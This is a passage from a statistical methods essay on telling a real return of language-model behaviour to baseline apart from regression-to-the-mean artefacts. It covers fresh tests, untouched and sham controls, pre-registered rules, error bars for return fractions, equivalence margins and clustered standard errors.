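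Adjusting the perturbation on the new questions also weakens the test. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) tests interventions on held-out prompts, which played no part in choosing where in the model to intervene, and distinguishes four versions of the test by what else is fixed. In the loosest version, the researchers refit the intervention's coefficients on the held-out prompts. In the strictest, they fix the locations, coefficients, directions and strength beforehand. Recalibrating the steering strength on the new questions is closer to the loosest version, because the new score partly reflects a choice made on the new data.

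A fresh test removes the bias from selection, but the result can still be imprecise. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's nominal number of candidate evaluations. This reduced the root-mean-square error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Hu and Tang estimate that distinguishing gains of a few points from noise would take a few hundred items.

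Another version of the loop included the fresh test without increasing the budget. It chose a rewrite on half of its items and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items, these loops ended 1.6 points below loops that used all the items for choosing, though the difference was within the noise. Holding items back gives a less biased estimate of the chosen rewrite's effect, but with so few items it also makes the choice less reliable.

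### More measurements before choosing

Another way to reduce regression is to make the selection scores more reliable. If a test has reliability $r$ and the researcher averages $k$ independent repeats of it, the reliability of the average is

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Averaging $k$ tests divides the error variance by $k$ and leaves the variance of the real differences unchanged. One test of 100 responses per vector has a reliability of 0.30, so the average of four such tests has a reliability of 1.2/1.9, or 0.63.

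By the same formula, a reliability of 0.90 would take 21 tests per vector, or 2,100 responses for each vector and 33,600 for all sixteen. The winner's expected fall on a retest would then be about 0.6 points instead of 6.8. A fresh test of the winner removes the same bias with a few hundred responses. The extra selection tests are worthwhile only if the researcher also wants a better vector, since they raise the winner's real lead over the pool from 2.9 points to about 5.

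A compromise is to test all sixteen vectors briefly and then retest the best four more thoroughly. But choosing the winner of the second round is another selection, so the winner still needs a fresh test.

Repetition reduces only the errors that change between repeats. If every repeat uses the same questions and the same judge, a vector that happens to suit them will keep its advantage in all 21 tests. It may lose that advantage in a follow-up with new questions, even though the calculated reliability was 0.90.

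Repeats can also reveal a false return. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked whether training models on their own answers made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Three repeats of the check gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The second drop was statistically significant, but neither of the others reproduced it. Had these been three successive checkpoints, the refusal rate would have seemed to fall well below its baseline and then recover almost completely. The researchers concluded only that any real change was smaller than about eleven points.

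### A second baseline

Researchers usually measure the baseline once, at the start. Measuring it again alongside the follow-up, on questions not used in setting up the study, guards against two errors.

An artefact can arise when researchers choose questions by how the original model answered them. If a model refuses each of many harmful requests 90% of the time, and a researcher keeps only the requests it refused on the first try, its baseline on these requests is 100% by construction. If fine-tuning then lowers the refusal rate to 50% and later training restores it to 90%, the model will seem to have recovered only 80% of what it lost. Here regression to the mean hides part of a real return. Retesting the original model on the same requests would give a baseline of about 90% and show that the recovery was complete.

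The other error comes from changes in the measurement. A stricter judge, a different server or an updated software library can shift the follow-up score. If the original model is measured the same way at the same time, its score should shift too, at least when the change affects all texts alike. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) remeasured the original model on the server setup used for the fine-tuned models. This shifted the estimated change from baseline by the same amount in all four training conditions, so the comparisons between conditions stayed the same.

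Saving responses lets evaluators check the judge separately. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of whether background material in a prompt improves a model's answers, had the same judge regrade 240 old answers about five weeks later. The judge gave 227 the same score, and the other 13 differed by one point on a scale from 0 to 5. A shift in the average score of regraded answers would point to the judge, because the text has not changed.

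A second baseline requires one more evaluation but no further training. It doesn't correct a perturbed score that was too high because the researcher selected it, so it works best together with a fresh test of the perturbed model.

### A control left alone

To measure how far selected scores fall on their own, a researcher can select cases by the same rule and retest them without intervening. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends showing the effect with data from either periods without an intervention or a control group. In Bland's eczema trial, the patients without active treatment were such a control group.

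A clinical trial has to assign different patients to the treatment and control groups, but a researcher can copy a language model exactly. To test whether further training restores the old behaviour, the researcher can train one copy of the perturbed model, leave the other unchanged, and give both the same test on the same day. When copying isn't possible, for example because the study compares separate training runs, the researcher can select all the runs by the same rule and assign them to the two groups at random.

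Xu and colleagues audited three rounds of self-training in Qwen3-8B, using a frozen copy of the original model as a control. They gave the copy the same evaluations as the trained models. Because the copy could not change, any apparent learning, loss or recovery in its results was an artefact. It answered the same 200 mathematics problems in two runs, with one answer per problem at temperature zero. Between the runs, it appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 problems and to learn to solve 6 others.

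The control needs as many measurements as the treated models, because every extra test is another chance for an apparent change. Xu and colleagues took 128 answers per problem on a larger set of 1,163 problems. Between two tests, the frozen model appeared to learn 4 problems and lose 5. When they grouped its evaluations into series of four, to match the trained models, the medians rose to 10 learned and 8 lost. Models trained with two forms of self-training lost 88 and 106 problems on the same set, so most of those losses were probably real.

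A single control can also mislead. Xu and colleagues took competition problems that the model had never solved in 128 tries before training and counted how many it solved at least once afterwards. On a second evaluation, the frozen model also solved 7 of 25 such problems at least once. The study had selected problems with the lowest possible score, so their scores could only stay the same or rise.

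All seven had exactly one correct answer, so requiring two correct answers for a gain would reduce the false-gain rate in this comparison to zero. But the study contained eleven independent evaluations of the untrained model, one from the start of each training condition or repeat. Across all 110 ordered pairs of these evaluations, the false-gain rate under the stricter rule was 5.8%. With only four evaluations, the estimate could be anywhere from 2.2 to 9.8%, and nine were needed to bring it reliably within two percentage points of 5.8%.

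In the steering example, too, a single control vector gives only a rough estimate of the expected fall. An untouched winning vector falls by 6.8 points on average, but with 100 responses per test, the standard deviation of that fall is nearly 6 points.

The untouched copy can't reveal side effects of the training that the other copy receives. In Xu and colleagues' study, a model trained on a stronger model's answers also adopted that model's long-winded style. The share of its answers cut off by the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, and the most effective training method appeared to be the most destructive. In a study of return to baseline, later training that shortened the answers would raise the score again, which could look like recovered ability. Recording the length of the answers at every test is easy and would expose the problem.

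### The sixteen vectors under two truths

In this example, a fresh test and an untouched control can separate a real return from an artefact. The unsteered model shows the behaviour in 10% of its responses, and the steering vectors raise that rate to 30% on average. The researcher picks the vector with the highest measured rate, trains the model on harmless text and tests the vector again. The training either has no effect on steering or lowers the rate under every vector by 10 points.

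| What the researcher compares | No return | Real return of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Selection score with follow-up | 39.7% to 32.9%: falls by 6.8 | 39.7% to 22.9%: falls by 16.8 |
| Fresh test with follow-up | 32.9% to 32.9%: no change | 32.9% to 22.9%: falls by 10.0 |
| Fall in the trained copy with fall in the untouched copy | 6.8 − 6.8 = 0 | 16.8 − 6.8 = 10.0 |

These figures are averages over many such studies. Both designs give the right answer on average, whereas a researcher who used neither would report a return of 6.8 points that never happened, or exaggerate a real one by two-thirds.

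They are also nearly the same design. The trained and untouched copies share one selection score, so subtracting one copy's fall from the other's cancels that score and leaves the difference between their second scores. Because the untouched copy's second score comes from a fresh test at the time of the follow-up, the comparison also cancels any change in the judge or server that affects both copies equally.

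The cancellation happens only when both copies use the same vector. If the researcher instead selects the best vector separately for each group, from that group's own pool of sixteen, the standard error of the comparison rises from about 6.5 points to about 8.

Even a standard error of 6.5 points is too large to detect a return of 10 points. With 400 responses in each of the two later tests, the standard error is just over 3 points, about a third of the return. The two tests use 800 responses in total, half of the 1,600 that the researcher used to choose the vector.

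### Sham perturbations

An unperturbed control shows how much of a return is due to noise and selection. A sham perturbation tests whether a real change depends on the perturbation's content or would follow any disturbance of the same size. For steering, the usual sham is a random vector with the same norm as the real one. McKenzie and colleagues used random feature sets for this purpose.

The sham has to go through the same selection as the real perturbation. If the researcher tests one random vector and compares it with the best of sixteen real ones, the random vector's expected fall is zero, so the whole 6.8-point artefact remains. Testing sixteen random vectors and following up the best one is fairer, but it takes another 1,600 responses and the two falls may still differ. If none of the random vectors changes the 10% baseline rate, each score has an error of 3 points. The best one will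 score about 5.3 points too high and fall by that amount on a retest. Subtracting its fall from the real vector's would leave a false return of 1.5 points. An untouched copy of the real vector is therefore a better measure of regression, and the sham is more useful for interpreting the change that remains.

Training experiments can also use sham controls. Kirouane and Petrocheilos followed their Greek fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and ran a control that gave rewards at random. With real rewards, the share of answers that lacked the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%. It stayed flat with random rewards, so the extra training steps alone did not cause the improvement. A study of whether later training restores a behaviour could use a similar control, with the same number of steps but without the content that supposedly restores it.

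Retraining with a new seed is another kind of sham, because it repeats the procedure without changing the recipe. Xu and colleagues did this for a method that trains a model on whichever of its answers wins a majority vote. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points with the first seed but fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the next two.

New seeds are usually the most expensive control. Xu and colleagues spent $282 on new seeds, compared with $27 on the frozen control and more careful scoring. The difference would be much greater for a large model.

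Sham prompts are easy to add to a study but also easy to spoil. *The Copy Ceiling* gave a model background material in its true form or in a shuffled, masked or irrelevant version. In the first set of runs, a limit of 1,536 tokens cut off 36 to 50% of the answers. Only 20 questions had a complete answer in every condition, and on those no difference was significant. The researchers also hadn't saved the inserted material, so they couldn't check what the model had seen in the sham conditions. They had to run the experiment again.

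### Choices made in advance

A fresh test corrects for selecting the perturbed score, but selecting among follow-up scores can also bias the result. Suppose the winning vector's rate stays at 32.9% and a researcher tests it on 100 responses at each of five later checkpoints. The lowest of the five scores will average about 5.5 points below the true rate. If the researcher reports that checkpoint as the point where the behaviour returned to baseline, the false return will be almost as large as the one caused by picking the best of sixteen vectors.

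The remedy is to write down the selection rule, the follow-up times and the main comparison before collecting the data. Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run, and archived the analysis script when 16 of the 336 runs had finished. In their earlier, exploratory runs on the bank messages, the loops had made the model worse. That result did not hold up in the planned study, where four of the eight loops ended below their starting accuracy.

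A plan also shows which results came from later decisions. In a separate experiment with a newer model, Hu and Tang added four seeds after seeing the results of the first four. They reported the combined results as exploratory, because a researcher who keeps adding seeds until an effect appears is also selecting results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set a target beforehand for how far reinforcement learning should improve obedience to the instruction "think in English". Obedience improved by 9.1 points, which they considered a real gain but reported as short of the target.

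A decision rule fixed in advance can still be useless if it ignores the noise. The Korean study compared the effect of one kind of training with three predictions, −1.40, −0.10 and +0.94 points. It matched the result from each of three seeds to the nearest prediction and required all three to agree, but results from different seeds had a standard deviation of 2.12 points. If the errors are normal and the true effect is exactly −0.10, all three results will be nearest to that prediction only about 1% of the time. They will agree on one of the wrong predictions about 12% of the time. The study acknowledges that its rule could not be used to choose between the predictions. A short calculation using a pilot estimate of the seed variance would have shown this before the training began.

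### Patterns in the timing and direction of change

When a study lacks these safeguards, its data may still contain clues. One is how quickly the score falls. Nesselroade and colleagues worked out what to expect from a group chosen for its first score, $x$, measured in standard deviations from the mean. If each later score has the same correlation $a$ with the first, the expected scores are

$$x,\quad ax,\quad ax,\quad ax,\ \ldots$$

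If the true scores stay fixed and the errors are independent, regression is complete at the first fresh test. A common mistake is to apply the correction factor $a$ again at every step. An initial deviation $x$ from the mean then becomes $ax, a^2x, a^3x$, which wrongly suggests that scores keep moving toward the mean.

If only regression to the mean is at work, the winning vector's expected score is 39.7% on the first test and 32.9% on every later one. A restoring process usually takes several steps or turns, so scores would keep falling. For example, suppose each round of further training removes 30% of the remaining distance from the 10% baseline. Fresh tests would then average 32.9% before that training and 26.0%, 21.2% and 17.9% after the first three rounds.

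However, a gradual fall can occur without a restoring process. Neighbouring checkpoints in a training run may share temporary ups and downs, so the further a checkpoint is from the selected one, the less their scores correlate. Later scores will then fall gradually toward the run's average rather than toward the original model's score. Nesselroade and colleagues show that very different processes can produce the same declining curve. A sudden fall can also occur with a restoring process, if the process finished before the first follow-up.

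Selecting a second time also restarts the regression. Suppose the winning vector scores exactly 30%, the pool average, on its second test, and the researcher singles it out because its effect seems to have vanished. Both scores now count as evidence about its underlying rate, and the expected third score is

$$30+\frac{0.3}{1+0.3}\times 9.7\approx 32.2$$

The score should rise by about 2 points, which could look like a suppressed behaviour starting to come back.

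A second clue is that regression also works backwards in time, as it did from tall children to their parents. In a steering study, the researcher can select the vectors with the highest follow-up scores and look up their earlier scores. If the changes are due only to noise, the top vector at follow-up will have scored 6.8 points lower the first time, and its effect will seem to have grown.

If the real return is 10 points, the winner of the first test falls by an average of 16.8 points between the first test and the follow-up. The winner of the follow-up falls by an average of only 3.2 points, provided that the spread and the error are the same in both rounds. Regression to the mean adds 6.8 points to the first fall and subtracts 6.8 from the second, so their average is the real return of 10 points.

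This check requires a follow-up score for all sixteen vectors, which takes another 1,600 responses. The same data also allow a simpler estimate, the change in the pool's average, which involves no selection among the vectors. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, a quarter of the standard error of the change for a single vector tested twice.

The third clue comes from the weakest perturbations. Regression to the mean raises low scores as well as lowering high ones, so the lowest-scoring of the sixteen vectors should score about 20.3% on the first test and 27.1% on the second, as though its effect had strengthened. A restoring process would instead move its underlying rate toward the 10% baseline. If that process lowers the rate by 10 points, the expected second score is 17.1%, and the vector's effect appears to weaken.

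That contrast depends on the baseline being well below the pool mean. If the unsteered rate equalled the pool mean of 30%, some vectors would raise the behaviour and others would suppress it. A restoring process would then pull high scores down and low scores up, just as regression does. An untouched control would still distinguish the two, because the control's scores would regress without any further training.

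## Measuring how much of a shift has been undone

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 10% of its responses at baseline, 30% just after fine-tuning and 18% at a later follow-up. Each rate comes from 200 independent responses, and nobody picked the perturbed score for being high. The return fraction is the part of the initial shift that the follow-up no longer shows:

$$R=\frac{P-F}{P-B}=\frac{30-18}{30-10}=0.60$$

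A value of 0 means the behaviour stayed where fine-tuning put it, and 1 means it went all the way back. All three rates contain error, so the fraction needs an error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate error bars for tests of language models, where they were still rare at the time. It treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions, so the ordinary formulas for sampling error apply.

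### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "returned"

With 200 responses per test, the follow-up is 8 points above the baseline, and the difference has a standard error of 3.4 points. The z-score is 2.3, which is significant at the 5% level, so some of the shift probably remains. With only 50 responses per test and the same percentages, the standard error would be 6.9 points and z would be 1.2. The researcher might then report that the behaviour was "no longer significantly different from baseline", although only the precision had changed.

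*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. If the true rates are 10% and 18%, a comparison with 50 responses per test will miss the difference about 79% of the time, and one with 200 responses per test will miss it about 36% of the time. A researcher who treats a non-significant difference as a full return to baseline will therefore find more full returns by running smaller tests. *Statistical significance and its critics* traces the usual warning, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", to the title of a paper by Altman and Bland.

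A second mistake would be to conclude from the small study that the behaviour fell between the perturbed test and the follow-up because the perturbed score differs significantly from the baseline (z = 2.6) and the follow-up score does not. Comparing the perturbed and follow-up scores directly gives a fall of 12 points with a standard error of 8.5 (z = 1.4), so the data, with 50 responses per test, don't show that any of the shift was undone.

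### An interval for the return fraction

The delta method approximates the error of a calculated quantity by asking how much it would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. For the return fraction, the rates of change are

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial P}=\frac{1-R}{P-B},\qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial F}=\frac{-1}{P-B},\qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial B}=\frac{R}{P-B}$$

The perturbed score is in both the numerator and the denominator. If luck raises it, both get larger, and the two effects partly cancel, which leaves the factor $1-R$. Squaring each rate of change, multiplying by the variance of that score and adding the results gives

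$$\operatorname{Var}(R)\approx\frac{(1-R)^2v_P+v_F+R^2v_B}{(P-B)^2}$$

where $v_P$, $v_F$ and $v_B$ are the variances of the three scores. With 200 responses each, these are 10.5, 7.38 and 4.5 squared points, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)\approx\frac{0.16\times10.5+7.38+0.36\times4.5}{400}=0.0267$$

The estimate is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.163 and a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.92. The behaviour has probably returned in part, but the amount undone could be anywhere from a little over a quarter of the shift to nearly all of it. The perturbed score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the two are not independent. Treating them as independent would give an interval of 0.13 to 1.07, which would not rule out a full return.

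The follow-up contributes 69% of the variance here, so extra responses are most useful in the follow-up. Error in the perturbed score matters less as the return gets closer to complete. If the follow-up equals the baseline, the fraction is 1 whatever the perturbed score was.

With 50 responses per test, the same formula gives an interval from −0.04 to 1.24, which includes both no return and an overshoot. Even this is too optimistic. The delta method always produces a symmetrical interval, whereas the uncertainty of a ratio is generally skewed, as *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* notes. An alternative is Fieller's method, which *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter* describes alongside the delta method. It takes a candidate value $\theta$ for the ratio and calculates

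$$(P-F)-\theta(P-B)$$

If $\theta$ is the true return fraction, this quantity averages zero. The interval contains every $\theta$ for which the quantity is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. With 200 responses, the interval is 0.24 to 0.93, close to the delta method's. With 50, it is −0.53 to 1.46, much wider, mostly at the lower end.

### When the ratio is unusable

Rates of 10%, 15% and 12% also give a return fraction of 0.60, but with 200 responses each, the initial shift is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The delta method gives an interval from −0.50 to 1.70. Fieller's interval includes every value, because the data are compatible with no initial shift.

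Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with a ratio of the same form, the proportion of a treatment's effect that a substitute measurement accounts for. This proportion is one minus the ratio of the remaining effect to the total effect. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes that it is undefined when the total effect is zero, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* says that intervals for it will be wide unless the total effect exceeds about four standard errors. The 20-point shift would need about 120 responses per test to meet that standard. It is 2.6 standard errors with 50 responses per test and 5.2 with 200.

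The return fraction is least reliable for a model that never changed. In that case, if the three scores have independent, normal errors of equal size, the median return fraction is 0.5, and half of all results fall outside the range from −0.37 to 1.37. The distribution's tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so averaging the return fractions of many behaviours doesn't produce a more stable estimate. A researcher who wants one figure for many behaviours should fix the expected direction of each shift beforehand, average the numerators and denominators separately, and then divide the first average by the second.

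When the shift is small or uncertain, the three rates and two differences in points are more informative than the ratio:

| | 200 responses per test | 50 responses per test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 10% (6.6 to 14.9) | 10% (4.3 to 21.4) |
| Perturbed rate | 30% (24.1 to 36.7) | 30% (19.1 to 43.8) |
| Follow-up rate | 18% (13.3 to 23.9) | 18% (9.8 to 30.8) |
| Undone: perturbed minus follow-up | 12 points (3.7 to 20.3) | 12 points (−4.6 to 28.6) |
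| Remaining: follow-up minus baseline | 8 points (1.2 to 14.8) | 8 points (−5.5 to 21.5) |

Readers should not judge the remaining difference by whether the intervals of the two rates overlap. With 200 responses, the baseline and follow-up intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference between the rates excludes zero. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian error bars for tests with repeated answers, advises researchers to declare a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious for claims of improvement, but it makes it too easy to claim a return to baseline when a difference remains.

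The intervals for the rates use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples better than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models with known pass rates. With 100 questions, the usual normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson's intervals and simple Bayesian ones were accurate even in small samples. For measures that are not plain averages, the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the error, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

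Their Bayesian method extends easily to the return fraction. If a test produced the behaviour in $s$ of $n$ independent responses, and every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior distribution of the rate is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. The researcher draws a rate from this distribution for each of the three tests, calculates the return fraction, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. If some draws put the perturbed rate at or below the baseline, the ratio may be meaningless.

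### Testing a claim of full return

An equivalence test can show that the remaining difference is too small to matter, although no amount of data can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher fixes a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the follow-up score minus the baseline score lies between −3 and +3. The standard version combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one against a difference of +3 or more and one against a difference of −3 or less. This is equivalent to requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin.

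Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the equivalence margin on the smallest effect of interest. In a study of return to baseline, the margin should also be small compared with the initial shift. A remaining difference of 3 points is 15% of a 20-point shift but 75% of a 4-point shift, so a 3-point margin could classify a model as fully returned when it has kept most of the smaller shift.

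If the baseline and follow-up rates are both $p$ and the margin is $m$, the number of independent responses needed in each test is approximately

$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta/2})^2}{m^2}=\frac{0.18\times(1.645+1.282)^2}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}700$$

for a rate of 10%, a margin of 3 points and an 80% chance of passing. The chance of failure, $\beta$, is halved because the interval can stick out on either side. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* uses the same approximation to choose its margins. If the model actually remains 1 point above its baseline, the requirement rises to about 2,900. With 200 responses per test, the 90% interval extends about 4.9 points either way, so even two identical scores of 10% would fail. Below about 540 responses per test, this remains true.

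The same calculation applies to claims that a compressed model, one stored in less memory, performs as well as the original. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* gives exact methods for normally distributed scores, but researchers who make such claims seldom choose a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 such claims and found that none stated a numerical margin in advance.

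Singh's planning formula uses 0.84 where the formula above uses 1.28. For this example, it gives about 1,240 responses per test. When the true difference is zero, that many responses give only about a 60% chance of passing, not the 80% he states. His published sample sizes therefore seem to be about 28% too low, which strengthens his complaint that most evaluations are too small for the claims they support.

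A follow-up can also pass an equivalence test and still differ significantly from the baseline, because a large study can measure a small difference precisely. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, 12 models performed equivalently in the two languages within a margin of 10 points, but four of them also showed a statistically significant difference of at most 4.8 points. Similarly, a return to baseline could be complete for practical purposes despite a small but significant difference, provided that the researcher chose the margin before seeing the result.

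Two models can have the same average score but answer different questions correctly. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same test. The two had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. Similarly, a model whose refusal rate has returned to 90% may be refusing different requests than before, so showing that the old behaviour came back also requires comparing its responses request by request.

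### Shared questions and repeated answers

All these sample sizes assume independent responses. Studies that use the same questions for every test can use smaller samples, because some of the differences between questions cancel. If two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of $r$ across questions, pairing them multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-r$. Miller calls this reduction "free" and recommends pairing wherever possible. In his worked example, he gives the reduction as a third for a correlation of 0.5, but his figures give a half.

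Suppose the baseline and the follow-up used the same 200 prompts. Of the 20 prompts that triggered the behaviour at baseline, 14 triggered it again, and so did 22 others. The results differ on 28 prompts, and pairing them by prompt lowers the standard error of the 8-point difference from 3.4 to 2.6 points. Pairing also reduces the number of prompts an equivalence test needs. If the baseline and follow-up both have rates of 10% and disagree on 8% of the prompts, the 3-point margin requires about 760 prompts instead of 1,700. But pairing helps only when some prompts are more likely than others to trigger the behaviour, because it works by cancelling that variation between prompts.

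The return fraction can use pairing as well. For each prompt $i$, the researcher calculates

$$u_i=(P_i-F_i)-R\,(P_i-B_i)$$

where $P_i$, $F_i$ and $B_i$ are the prompt's scores in the three tests and $R$ is the overall return fraction. The standard error of $R$ is then the standard deviation of the $u_i$, divided by $\sqrt n$ and by the initial shift $P-B$. This is the delta method again, but the correlations between tests now enter automatically.

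Repeated answers to the same prompt have the opposite effect if a researcher counts them as independent. Twenty prompts answered ten times each also give 200 responses. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the rate is

$$1+(10-1)\times0.3=3.7$$

times as large as for 200 separate prompts, and the data are worth only about 54 independent responses. If each test used its own 20 prompts, the interval for the return fraction would widen from 0.28–0.92 to roughly −0.02–1.22.

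The remedy is to average the answers to each prompt and calculate the standard error across prompts, or to use a clustered standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_{i}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of one response, $\bar s$ is the average score of all $n$ responses, and $c$ is a cluster of related responses. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so the standard error grows when related responses tend to err in the same direction. For the return fraction, the $u_i$ replace the deviations. The same formula applies to different questions that share a source. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points from the ordinary formula.

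Clustered errors need enough clusters to be reliable. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a benchmark that makes many variants of each problem template. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the ten-template tests, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustered errors, raised this to 85%. In a separate experiment with 40 programming tasks from a single software repository, the intervals contained the right value 0% of the time, because one cluster contains no information about how clusters differ.

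Qiu estimated the correlation from other data and used it to widen the intervals, which restored coverage to between 93 and 98% on the concentrated mathematics tests. A steering study with a handful of prompts could do the same using results from earlier models, if the prompts cluster similarly in those results, but using more prompts would be safer.

### Estimates that build in the expected regression

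Pairing and clustering correct the error bar, but they don't correct a perturbed score that is too high because of how it was selected. The best remedy for that bias is a fresh test. If nobody ran one, shrinkage can estimate the underlying rate by pulling the score toward the average of the pool it was selected from.

The best of the sixteen steering vectors scored 39.7%, and shrinkage gives it an estimated rate of 32.9%, with a 95% interval of about 28.0 to 37.8. If later training then lowers the rate by 10 points, to an average of 22.9%, and the baseline is 10%, the raw scores give a return fraction of 16.8/29.7, or 0.57. The shrunken estimate gives the correct fraction, 10.0/22.9, or 0.44. If training had left the rate unchanged, the raw scores would have given 0.23 and the shrunken estimate zero.

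That success depends on knowing the pool's average and reliability. With only sixteen vectors, about one pool in five will by chance have scores that vary less than error alone would predict, and its estimated reliability will then be zero. The method also assumes that nothing distinguished the winner from the other vectors beforehand and that the true rates are roughly normally distributed. The earlier pool with one outstanding vector violates the second assumption.

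Hierarchical models estimate the averages, the variances and the amount of shrinkage together. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses them to decide when a test has collected enough answers. Its models group answers by question, and questions by combination of language model and task, and partly pool information across questions. The fewer answers a question has, the more its estimate depends on the other questions.

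*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how models carry grammatical generalisations from one language to another, fitted a model of this kind to 72 separate training runs. Adapted to a study of return, it would be

$$\Pr(\text{behaviour})=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}(\mu_c+a_i+b_r)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the level in condition $c$ (baseline, perturbed or follow-up), $a_i$ is the effect of prompt $i$ and $b_r$ is the effect of training run $r$. The function $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ converts any number into a probability. The prompt effects handle repeated answers, and the run effects handle the luck of training. With only one run per condition, the data cannot separate $b_r$ from $\mu_c$, and the result depends on what the researcher assumed about the variation between runs. The formula also assumes that a perturbation shifts every prompt equally on the logit scale, so a study in which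 some prompts respond much more than others needs an extra term for that.

Shrinking the three conditions toward a common level can create a false return. Suppose the perturbed and follow-up rates are both 30%, but the first comes from 200 responses and the second from 50. A statistical model that gives every condition the same prior, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points, will estimate the rates as 28.1% and 24.1%, because it shrinks the rate from the smaller sample more. About a fifth of the shift will seem to have disappeared. To avoid this, a study of return should give the level in each condition its own broad prior and pool only the effects of items and runs, as *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* does.

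The return fraction also depends on the scale. The rates of 10%, 30% and 18% give a fraction of 0.60 on the rate scale and 0.50 on the logit scale. Neither is wrong, but a researcher should convert the estimates back into rates before calculating the fraction, or state which scale it refers to.

### What to report

A paper that claims a return should give the three rates, the amount undone and the amount remaining in points, and an interval for each. It can add the return fraction if the initial shift is at least four standard errors from zero. If it claims a full return, it should state the margin and when the researchers chose it. Miller suggests printing the number of questions and clusters beside each score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the ordinary and clustered results together where possible, because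 the gap between them shows how much the structure of the test matters. For pass-or-fail scores, it advises checking the usual linear models against a logistic or rank-based method.

Singh also asks researchers to release the result for every question. In a study of return, this means releasing the results of all three tests with matching question labels, so that readers can calculate paired errors and see whether the same answers came back. Saved responses are useful for checking the judge, and they also let a laboratory rescore all three tests with one version of the scoring rules if those rules change between the perturbed test and the follow-up. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's text, the model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.
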